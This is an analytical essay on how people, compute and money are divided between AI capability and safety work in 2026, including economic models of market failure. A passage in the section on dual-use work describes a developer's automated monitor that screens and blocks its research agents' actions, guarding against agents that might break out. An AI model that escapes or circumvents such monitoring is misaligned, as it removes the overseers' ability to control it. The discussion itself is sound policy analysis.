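# Commercial and government incentives to use AI for capability or for safety

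## What each side receives in people, money and computing power

Companies and governments mostly sell artificial intelligence (AI) products or use AI to write software, speed up research and equip armed forces. Far fewer people work to prevent harm from AI systems, whether someone misuses a system or it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Economists, executives, legislators and campaigners disagree about why this gap exists and whether it matters. The disagreement sharpened in 2026, as revenue at leading AI companies climbed steeply and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of one of them, Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down together.

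Some argue that markets supply too little safety because most of the people who would benefit from it never pay for it. Others answer that customers and investors already pay for it, since few firms want to buy a product that fails or embarrasses them. Opponents of regulation argue that safety rules cost more than the harm they prevent. Some researchers would first use AI to reduce its own dangers, while others want developers to shift computing power to safety together, so that none falls behind by doing it alone. Much of the disagreement is about facts, including how competition affects safety spending, whether developers pay for the harm they cause, and whether foreign governments push developers toward capability or safety. Nearly everyone accepts that capability gets more resources than safety, but estimates of the gap depend heavily on what is counted.

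### Terms and actors

*Capability use* is building or deploying AI to achieve the user's own goal, such as profit, research or military advantage. For example, a bank might use a model to draft loan contracts. *Safety work* is meant to prevent harm from AI systems. It includes testing, safeguards, policy and alignment research, which tries to make a system pursue the aims its designers intend. An engineer who checks, before release, whether a chatbot will help someone make a poison is doing safety work. *Defensive use* is deploying AI to prevent harm, whether or not that harm comes from AI. For example, a hospital might run a model over its own software to find and repair flaws before criminals find them, and it may well pay for this out of self-interest.

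Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, train the most capable general-purpose models and decide how much safety work goes into them before anyone else uses them. Adopting firms pay to use the models. Investors supply the capital and want a return. Governments support both capability and safety, since they buy AI for administration and war but also pay for testing bodies and write rules. Insurers price the harm they agree to cover, and charities fund a good part of the safety work outside companies.

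The dispute borrows some terms from economics. An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than those who chose it. If a developer releases a model that helps criminals break into a hospital, the harm falls on the hospital and its patients. A *public good* benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so few have reason to pay. A published method for detecting dangerous behaviour in models is close to a public good because every rival can use it for free. The *safety tax* is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safer. Anthropic accepted such a delay when it put off training a powerful new model over security concerns, as The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026).

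### People

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, contains the widest count of people who do safety work. McAleese estimated about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time employees count as one), with about 600 in technical research and about 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. He listed 70 technical organisations and 49 others, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and published output, and settled on a number he called "an intuitive guess". The largest entries, which are small by the standards of any industry, are the UK's AI Security Institute with 75 across both lists, the European AI Office with 50 and Anthropic with 40.

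In 2022 McAleese had put the whole field at 400. Taken at face value, his 2022 and 2025 estimates imply growth of about 40% a year. The curves he fitted to the 2025 data show slower growth, at 21% a year for technical posts and roughly 30% for the rest. Part of the difference arises because the second count included organisations that he had left out of the first. Extending the fitted rates by a year gives about 1,400 posts in autumn 2026, though this is an extrapolation rather than a count. One commenter compared the 21% with data on capability researchers, whose number he thought was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If technical safety researchers kept increasing by 21% a year and capability researchers by 35%, the ratio of safety to capability researchers would halve in a little over six years.

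Other readers disputed the total itself. The most basic complaint was that McAleese had counted only people at organisations with a safety label, and so missed university researchers who do the same work without it. He accepted this. In a 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum about the old figure of 400 people, he had already said he suspected that academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations and that the true number could be much higher. Readers also noted that several Chinese groups were missing. Other complaints suggested that the total was too high. A member of one research centre listed with 25 posts guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work bears on the risks of advanced AI.

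McAleese's count is probably too low, but his revisions don't show by how much. One reader noticed that they had raised his figures for past years as well as for the present. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps finding people who had been in the field all along, he is probably still missing some, and that the real total is 50 to 100% above his count, or between 1,650 and 2,200. But McAleese had also changed his model between the two posts. The old version assumed that an organisation starts with one person and grows steadily, while the new one assumes that it always had its present size. This change inflates the figure for every early year, whether or not he found anyone new.

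The second count covers developers only. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked four of them how many people they employ to work on safety, and they declined to answer. She then turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, and published its findings in March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI whose tasks included aligning models with human values, securing them, or keeping users from psychological harm. It found 373 such people among more than 11,000 employees, or about one in thirty, according to Mint's reprint of the column.

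OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the figure was too low, but again declined to supply a better one. Anthropic disputed the count of 119 for its own staff and argued that all its key teams work on safety. The objection has some merit, because a count of specialists misses safety work done by generalists. If each of the 11,000 employees spent a tenth of their time on safety, the four companies would have the equivalent of 1,100 full-time safety staff, three times what Glass.ai found, even if nobody held a safety job. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claim, because only the developers hold the necessary records. Glass.ai also counted generously, including people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders who report flaws for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts.

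The two counts differ sharply for the same companies. McAleese lists 105 posts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, 85 of them technical, while Glass.ai found 119 people at Anthropic alone. McAleese counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or on studying the inner workings of models, and inferred their size largely from published research. Glass.ai included security staff and people who protect users. The definition of a safety job can change a company's figure threefold, but replacing McAleese's entries with the Glass.ai number would raise his total for the field by only about a quarter, to just under 1,400.

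The best available figure for the capability side covers only the United States. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, estimated that 519,000 people there worked on AI development in March 2026. Its researchers trained a classifier to pick out job advertisements for people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, then applied the same definition to a large set of employee profiles. They left out workers who merely use AI tools, which makes their figure much smaller than earlier ones. The 1,100 people on McAleese's safety list amount to about one for every 470 people in CSET's estimate. His list also includes people in Britain, Europe and a few Chinese bodies, so comparing it with a worldwide count of AI developers would make the safety share even smaller. But most of the people CSET counted build products such as recommendation engines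 and fraud detectors, and few work on the systems that worry safety researchers most.

### Computing power

Headcounts are a less useful measure of research effort once AI does much of the research. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to its application to list its shares, as cited in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A month earlier, about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) were running at any one time on its main internal platform. What those agents work on depends on who gets the compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models.

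In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, by Aditya Soni of Reuters, reports that in one sample week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, so it describes both figures as conservative. Business Today, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, adds the company's caution that some safety research needs human expertise more than computing power. For instance, a team that spends a month reading a model's answers adds very little to the compute counted as safety work.

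These are the most direct measurements in the sources here of how a frontier developer divides its research effort, but they cover only one company in one week. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, so its rivals may well devote less to it. Anthropic also did the sorting itself, though it has promised to admit outside evaluators to monitor such figures. It expects the numbers to shift if the industry agrees to slow down. The gap between 6% and 12% also matters because AI is leading more of the research. The share of Anthropic's research that its model Claude "leads", meaning that the model completes most of a task from a brief instruction under human oversight, rose from about 1% in March to 26% in August. If AI took over most of the research and kept its present division of compute, the overall safety share would rise towards 12%, but nobody can yet say whether that will happen.

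Developers use their chips to serve customers as well as to do research, so safety's share of total compute is smaller than its share of research compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a hypothetical developer that uses 66% of its compute for capability research. If safety took 6% of this developer's research compute, as it does at Anthropic, all research would take about 70% of total compute and safety research 4.2%. If all research took 40% of total compute, safety research would take 2.4%. Neither figure includes the compute used to screen customers' requests for dangerous content, which is a kind of safety work but not research.

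Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working supply of AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If all five matched the 4.2% above and nobody else spent any compute on safety, the safety share of world AI compute would be at most about 2%. This bound is rough because it applies one company's figure for a single week to the whole industry, and it is probably too high.

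### Money

Company accounts rarely list safety spending separately, but the money on the capability side is now unusually visible. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. The Indian Express reported that the company took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year before, and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. Applying the 6% safety share to that entire bill would give $537 million for six months. If July's division was typical, the actual amount for safety research must be lower, because part of the bill pays for serving customers.

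Anthropic's commitments to future spending are far larger, and estimates of them vary widely. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by 2030. The Indian Express reports that The New York Times reached a total of up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of it conditional. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report of around $450 billion in cloud agreements over seven to ten years. The totals differ because they include different contracts, leases and conditions. Since one estimate can be double another, there is reason to be wary of any precise-sounding ratio that uses one as its denominator.

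The whole safety field costs roughly $330 million a year if each of McAleese's 1,100 posts costs $300,000 in pay and overheads. That figure per post is an assumption, and perhaps a low one for the developers' own staff. Anthropic alone spends 54 times as much on computing, or $17.9 billion a year at the pace of the first half of 2026. It also held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to pay the field's assumed wage bill for about four centuries. A lack of cash therefore does not explain why safety work at Anthropic is small, and scarce chips, scarce senior researchers and the fear of falling behind are likelier reasons.

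Governments contribute more people than one might expect, but less money. The UK institute, the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, account for 135 of the jobs McAleese counted, about an eighth of his total. He attributed only ten to CAISI. A draft bill in the US Congress, the Great American AI Act, would authorise CAISI to spend $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. At its first-half pace, Anthropic spends that much on computing every two days. CAISI's money may never be authorised, because House Democrats signalled strong opposition to the draft and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical. The Chinese government's safety spending raises separate difficulties, which belong under the question of foreign governments.

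Charitable money could abruptly increase funding for safety. Anthropic has issued about 847 million shares to a subsidiary that it set up for public benefit, and they would be worth some $63 billion at the assumed listing price of $74. Anthropic's founders have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares. Spending 1% of that $63 billion in one year would cover the safety field's assumed cost almost twice over. But the subsidiary's shares will fund safety work only if somebody sells them and spends the proceeds on it, and health or poverty would be equally proper uses. The wealth also exists only because the capability business succeeded, so future safety donors would have a stake in that business.

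Campaign money has already shifted towards AI safety. Leading the Future, a political action committee (PAC, an American body that raises money to influence elections), started in 2025 with the aim of discouraging AI regulation. It had more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October 2026 it had reported a quarter without new donations, while committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of election money. Election spending doesn't fund testing or research, but this shift suggests that the imbalance between capability and safety can differ from one kind of resource to another and can change quickly.

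### Paying customers

Demand for capability has grown faster than any of the safety figures. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000, up from about 950 the year before, and more than 1,900 of them paid at least $1 million. That is about eleven customers paying at least $100,000 for every person in McAleese's count. Some of them surely want reliability and security, though how much they pay for it is disputed between those who trust the market and those who do not. Others use Claude for defensive purposes, but revenue figures do not count them separately.

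The same prospectus gives some indication of what refusing customers would cost. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. On the $33 billion it earned in the first nine months, this comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, at least five times the assumed annual cost of the entire safety field. Many of these customers were probably rival developers who train their own models on Claude's answers, so the sum doesn't measure revenue from dangerous use. But it does show that strict enforcement can cost a company much more in lost revenue than in salaries for the people who enforce its terms.

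### Why the ratios run from one in eight to one in nine thousand

The table lists the counts from most to least favourable to safety. The two payroll rows depend on the assumption described above, and the CAISI rows depend on the draft bill, also described above.

| Comparison | Safety side | Whole or capability side | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research carried out by AI, Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 12% | 100% | 1 in 8 | Soni |
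| All research compute, Anthropic, same week | 6% | 100% | 1 in 17 | Soni |
| Staff of four developers, March 2026 | 373 | over 11,000 | 1 in 30 | Mint |
| Staff of Anthropic (March against September 2026) | 119 | 5,300 | 1 in 45 | Mint, Mowshowitz |
| Assumed yearly payroll of the safety field against Anthropic's yearly computing bill | $330 million | $17.9 billion | 1 in 54 | McAleese, The Indian Express |
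| Proposed CAISI budget against the same bill | $100 million | $17.9 billion | 1 in 180 | Transformer, The Indian Express |
| Safety posts against US AI developers | 1,100 | 519,000 | 1 in 470 | McAleese, CSET |
| Ten years of the CAISI budget against Anthropic's commitments | $1 billion | $900.9 billion | 1 in 900 | Transformer, Mint |
| One year of the payroll against the same commitments | $330 million | $900.9 billion | 1 in 2,700 | McAleese, Mint |
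| One year of the CAISI budget against the same commitments | $100 million | $900.9 billion | 1 in 9,000 | Transformer, Mint |

The last three rows show how easily a comparison can produce a dramatic ratio. Comparing one year of a budget with contracts that run for a decade gives one in nine thousand, while counting ten years of the budget gives one in nine hundred. A ratio in the thousands usually comes from dividing a yearly flow by a long-term total, or a small group of specialists by a whole population.

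The share that safety posts represent depends on the comparison group. McAleese's 1,100 posts equal a tenth of the staff of the four developers that Glass.ai studied, but one in 470 of the people who build AI in the United States. Compared with the users of a product that has 110 million of them, they would be one in 100,000. The comparison with users is a poor measure of neglect, because a safeguard that engineers build into a model protects every user of that model. The number of engineers therefore need not grow in step with the number of users, just as a car maker does not hire another crash-test engineer for each thousand drivers. More users do bring more varied misuse that somebody has to deal with, but this calls for modest growth in staff rather than proportional growth.

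The right denominator depends on the decision at issue. To judge how a developer weighs safety against capability, the natural base is its own research compute and research staff, and safety's share there is somewhere between one in eight and one in fifty. The staff ratios probably understate safety's share of researchers, because the totals include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. The CSET figure is more useful to a student wondering where the jobs are: American employers advertised 331,445 AI development jobs in 2025, about 300 for every safety post that McAleese found anywhere. Spending on chips and data centres helps show how fast the systems that need safeguards will arrive, but it is little guide to whether a given safety team has enough to work with.

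### Work that serves both ends

Every row of the table depends on distinguishing safety work from capability work, but often no one can separate the two cleanly. The standard example is training a model to follow instructions. A model that does what the user asks is less likely to delete the wrong files or invent a medical dose. It is also a much better product, so developers would do this training even if there were no safety researchers. Techniques from safety research may also make models more useful, so that they sell faster and reach more people before anyone has studied them properly.

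The reported safety share depends heavily on how a company counts research that serves both safety and capability. If *s* is the share of research compute that goes to safety alone, *d* is the share that serves both ends, and *w* is the fraction of that mixed work counted as safety, the reported share is *s* + *w* × *d*. Anthropic set *w* at zero for work that serves the two ends equally. If, for illustration, the 6% were all pure safety work and another 20% of its research compute were mixed, counting half of the mixed work as safety would raise the share to 16%, and counting all of it would raise the share to 26%. A company that wanted to look responsible could therefore report a much higher safety share without changing how it used its compute.

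Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents is an example of safety work that also helps make capability research possible. An automated monitor screens every action on the company's main research platform before the agents carry it out. In August 2026 it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A second system passed around 50 urgent cases a week to human reviewers. The monitoring protects the public from agents that might break out and do damage. It equally protects Anthropic's code and data from those agents, and no sensible company would run 30,000 of them on its systems without that protection.

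Defining safety work by its purpose, as work meant to prevent harm, settles some of these cases but not others, because purposes inside a company are mixed and outsiders cannot see them. Dean and Larsen propose that developers log every computing job with its type, user, model and hours, and they try to distinguish capability research from other research in a way an auditor could apply. They expect developers to look for loopholes once something depends on the result. With extra checks, they argue, auditors could hold the error to about 6%. That margin might be enough for their aim, which is to verify a slowdown. But if it means six percentage points of a developer's total compute, it is as large as the entire safety share that Anthropic reported for its research. Proposals that each developer devote a minimum share of compute to safety face this problem.

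### From a ratio to a shortfall

Parmy Olson treats the 373 people as evidence that the developers do not mean what they say about safety. One of her comparisons is Google DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won the chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize and the company much praise, although only about a dozen of some 4,000 employees formed the core team. She sees this as a company getting a great deal of credit for a small effort. The example can as easily show how much a small team can achieve, since a dozen people solved a problem that biologists had failed to solve for decades. Olson also finds it thin that one person wrote most of the 84-page constitution that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's conduct. Yet the document bears on every conversation the model has, and it is hard to see how fifty authors would have improved it.

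McAleese made a similar argument from history. He listed large technical projects with roughly as many staff as he thinks AI safety might need: about 3,000 researchers on the Human Genome Project, 2,000 on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, and 3,000 on site at the CERN particle physics laboratory. He concluded that a few thousand capable and focused people can make progress on a major problem. He got these numbers from ChatGPT with web search, so they deserve little trust individually. A more serious problem with the analogy is that safety researchers study systems that other people are changing at the same time, with far more compute and on a schedule the researchers do not set, whereas the genome did not change while biologists were reading it. A reader replied to McAleese that putting in too few resources would be much worse than putting in too many. That is plausible where the harm could be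 very large and permanent, but it does not show how many would be too many.

A low ratio therefore doesn't prove a shortfall on its own. Airlines employ far more people to fly planes and sell seats than to investigate crashes, and flying is safe. Showing a shortfall also requires showing that another dollar or researcher devoted to safety would prevent more harm than it costs, and that nobody with the power to spend it has sufficient reason to do so. The counts don't establish either point, so the economic argument about markets has to establish both.

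## The view that markets supply too little safety

A market failure occurs when people who sensibly pursue their own interests pass up something worth more to society than it costs. On this view, developers spend too little on AI safety because most of the benefit goes to people who never pay them, and no other buyer makes up the difference. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risk in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, but they don't recommend a policy. Jones (2025) estimates how much a country should spend in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that unregulated firms will adopt a dangerous technology too quickly.

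### Why users outnumber the people who pay for prevention

Customers with different goals, such as a law firm, a game studio and a hospital's billing office, can all pay for the same general-purpose model without coordinating. Preventing harm has few natural buyers. The future victim of a fraudster who uses a chatbot doesn't know he will be cheated, has no contract with the developer, and would get only a small share of the benefit from any safeguard he helped to fund. Demand for this kind of protection comes mostly from bodies that act on behalf of others, such as governments and charities, and from developers who worry about their own products.

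The gains from using AI also arrive sooner than the harms and are easier to see. A marketing agency that finishes a campaign in one day instead of five notices the saving on its next payroll. If the same model gives slightly wrong medical advice to a million people, the harm emerges over several years, and hardly any of them could show which answer hurt them. Bengio and colleagues argue that private actors have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Their example is sexual imagery made with AI without the subject's consent, which causes the victim psychological and social harm that does not appear in anyone's accounts.

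Rivals can copy published safety findings for free, and a developer that keeps a finding secret leaves the public exposed to risks from other developers' models. Capability research also leaks, but a more capable model earns money in the months before others catch up, whereas a method for detecting dangerous behaviour may earn very little even while only one company has it.

Charging for the prevention of harm is a serious problem only when the seller cannot withhold the protection from anyone. For example, a safeguard that keeps a model from helping someone make a pathogen protects a whole population, including everyone who declines to contribute. People who think markets supply too little safety often make the broader claim that nobody can charge for a harm that did not happen. That claim is false, since businesses pay for locks, sprinklers and antivirus software without ever learning which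 burglary, fire or attack they avoided. They pay because the protection covers whoever buys it and lapses when the buyer stops paying.

Markets reward some safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) starts from the premise that business customers will pay for a model that spares them costs. But according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), companies will tend to underinvest in preventing harm to people who are not their customers, such as pedestrians whom a self-driving car might hit. Customers, too, can pay for safety only if they can recognise it. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what went wrong in training and how a model did on internal tests, while outsiders often do not.

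The argument is mostly theoretical. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition in the same series, noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and based its concern on economic principles and evidence from other industries. It also acknowledged that a company could lose so much trust after a risky release that its long-term interest favours safety more than short-term competition would suggest. The argument therefore suggests that markets supply too little safety, but not how large the shortfall is.

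### A safeguard that society wants and the firm refuses

Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, an expected harm of $100 million. Suppose also that the developer would bear only 5% of any harm, through compensation, fines and lost business. A $20 million safety measure that halved the risk would save society $50 million in expectation but save the developer only $2.5 million. The developer would therefore lose $17.5 million by buying it. A manager who wanted to make a profit would turn it down, even if she understood the risk and meant no harm.

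More generally, if a measure lowers the probability of a harm of size *H* by *p*, and the firm bears a share *b* of the harm, society gains if the measure costs less than *p* × *H*, but the firm gains only if it costs less than *b* × *p* × *H*. In the example, society would gain from any measure that costs between $2.5 million and $50 million, but the firm would not buy it.

The 5% is an assumption, and the firm's decision depends heavily on it. The firm would buy the $20 million measure if it bore 40% of the harm, or if the safeguard brought in another $17.5 million of profit from customers who valued it. Bengio and colleagues think it unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, so the true share is hard to guess. The decision also depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of the same disaster were one in a thousand, halving it would save society only $5 million,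 and the firm would be right to refuse a $20 million measure.

If four rivals faced the same risk and could copy the measure for free, it would save society $250 million. The five firms together would save only $12.5 million, so they would not buy it even as a group. If each firm bore 10% of the harm, the group would save $25 million and could profitably share the cost, although no firm would buy the measure alone to save $5 million. An industry body could arrange this cost-sharing, but it could not make its members care about harm that falls outside the industry.

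The gap is widest for harm that would destroy the firm along with everybody else. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, noted that developers could earn trillions of dollars by automating the economy but would face no liability if their systems caused human extinction, and called this "privatized profits but socialized harms". US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety policies. On that valuation, a chief executive would give up $100,000 to remove a 1% risk to her own life, while removing the same risk to 340 million Americans would be worth $34 trillion. Her wish to stay alive probably explains some of what developers do for safety, but it reflects only a tiny fraction of the harm.

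An opponent can reply that developers don't capture all the good they do either. If a model helps a university find a drug, most of the benefit goes to patients who never paid the developer. Gans (2024) observes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that economists have usually worried that innovation is too slow for this reason. A developer that captured 5% of the benefits and bore 5% of the harms would release only models whose benefits exceed their harms. It would still refuse the $20 million safeguard, but it would also refuse many worthwhile capability projects.

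Whether markets supply too little safety relative to capability therefore depends on whether developers capture a larger share of the benefits than they bear of the harms. They probably do, because customers pay by contract for what they get, while injured third parties have to find out who hurt them and then sue. But the general argument about externalities doesn't establish how far the two shares differ, and it is weaker than its supporters sometimes suppose.

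### How much spending would be worthwhile

Jones, an economist at Stanford University, treats society as a single person who must decide how much to spend on reducing the risk of extinction. This person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and protection *x*. Extinction may come at the end of the period with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If she survives, the rest of her life is worth *V*, and a factor β discounts that value to the present. She chooses *x* to make *u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V* as large as possible, where *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction she gets from consumption. At the best choice, the last dollar of protection costs her as much satisfaction today as it gains her in expected survival:

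*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) β*V*

Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*) × *c* leaves *x*/*c* on the left. If *s* is the share of income she spends on protection, *x*/*c* equals *s*/(1 − *s*), and the condition becomes

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones assumes it is at least 0.01, so 1% more spending would cut a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. He also assumes that the risk of extinction from AI is 1% over two decades. A life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption at the American average of $56,000 a year. Jones multiplies these three numbers (0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%) and concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be optimal.

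Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. The two cases also differ in a way that matters to the market-failure argument. People who stayed at home during the pandemic protected themselves first, so they had a private reason to bear the cost, while someone who donates to AI safety research has little such reason.

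In the fuller version of the model, Jones assumes a 1% risk ten years from now. Unlimited spending could remove half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on protection every year for a decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The optimum falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. These calculations exclude the welfare of people not yet born. Including future people equal in number to the present population raises the optimum to 29.5%.

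Jones then ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn values. The risk, for example, ranged from zero to 2%, and the share of it that could be removed ranged from none to all. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. But in 33.1% of the runs, the best policy was to spend nothing. This happens when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Lowering the baseline risk to 0.1%, or making spending one-fifth as effective, is enough on its own to bring optimal spending to zero.

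The high percentages are difficult to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Over ten years, 15.8% of an average American's consumption is about $88,000. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life, so the supposedly optimal policy costs more than twice what it gains. Jones appears to have mixed two units of time in the March 2025 draft. He measures income and spending over the whole ten-year period, but the value of life in single years of consumption.

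Using the same unit for both divides the value-of-life term by ten, which lowers the short formula's result from 1.8% of GDP a year to about 0.18%. In the fuller model, the baseline optimum drops to zero, because even the first dollar spent on protection would yield only about 42 cents of benefit. The simulation averages have the same problem. Some spending is still optimal under the short formula because the first small sums are highly productive there, whereas in the fuller model their effect is tied to what a whole year's GDP would achieve.

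A higher risk restores the case for large spending. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged and the units corrected, the first dollar spent would bring a benefit of about $2.10. The answer therefore depends on the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending, and Jones assumed values for both. His ranges are wide because no experiment can show how much a research programme has lowered the probability of extinction.

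So much money would also be hard to spend well. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. At the $300,000 per post assumed earlier for the safety field, this would pay for some 960,000 posts, nearly twice CSET's estimate of the number of people who develop AI in the United States. Nobody could hire that many competent safety researchers within a few years.

Money might be spent faster on computing power than on salaries. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that gives 5% of its compute to safety research, 50% to capability research and 45% to customers. Moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the main scenario. Gan stresses that such figures follow from assumed risk judgments and are not estimates of the actual danger. Safety research can also advance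 capability, which would undo part of the benefit. $290 billion is sixteen times what Anthropic spends on computing in a year, so spending it on compute for safety research would also take years.

The market-failure view does not depend on spending this large. Doubling the safety field for ten years would cost roughly $3.3 billion at the assumed $330 million a year. If 340 million Americans face a 1% risk of extinction and each life is valued at $10 million, the extra spending pays for itself by lowering that risk by one in a million, from 1% to 0.9999%. This is a better argument for spending more than Jones's percentages because it requires such a small reduction in risk. But nobody could detect a change that small, so the same calculation would justify almost any project whose backers say it makes extinction less likely, including useless ones. The argument supports a larger field only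 if there is some independent reason to think the work succeeds.

Jones's calculation also doesn't address who would pay. The single person in his model stands for a whole society and bears all the costs and benefits of her choice. The model therefore describes how much people should collectively spend on safety, but it doesn't show that markets will spend less. Jones relies on the externality argument for that claim. He writes in his conclusion that the actions of AI labs involve "huge externalities" and asks whether the government should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

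### Slower adoption when damage is permanent

Acemoglu and Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, apply the externality argument to the speed at which an economy takes up AI. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as cyberattacks that disrupt production. If this disaster occurs, every sector that uses the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to remove chatbots once pupils rely on them, even after it becomes clear that the chatbots harm learning.

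Waiting is valuable in this model because each year without a disaster is mild evidence that the technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% probability that a disaster will ever happen and, if it does, an average of 20 years before it arrives. By their formula, the probability that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40. A sector should switch to the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, so the least dangerous sectors should switch first. The expected loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology, and how much lasting damage it would suffer.

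For their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage would be between one and five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully, and if it improves by 3.8%, almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because, in this model, a more powerful technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and rapid growth puts most of the benefit far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of the total benefit. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner, although adoption should still be gradual.

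Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning about irreversible damage is more convincing than their dates, and the 40 years should not be taken as advice about AI. They assume that the new technology starts out exactly as good as the old one, so early users would gain almost nothing, and under their condition even the safest sector waits about 18 years. AI is already much better than older software at some tasks, so waiting would mean giving up more benefits. The model also includes no protection other than delay. They acknowledge that faster adoption can be optimal if regulation or something else can prevent misuse, and they ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

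Firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. In one illustration, a firm's use of the technology could do damage worth four times its output, but the firm takes only half of that damage into account. Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so platforms might be among the first to adopt the technology when they should be among the last.

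A government could correct this with a tax on each sector equal to the expected harm that its firms ignore, but it would need to know a great deal about harms that have not happened yet. Acemoglu and Lensman show that, without such a tax, a government can still improve on an unregulated market by barring the most dangerous sectors from the technology until the risk has fallen, while letting the rest choose freely. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that a tax on harm also leads developers to different decisions, because they disagree about how dangerous their systems are and a regulator cannot observe what they believe. It proposes that the regulator choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system.

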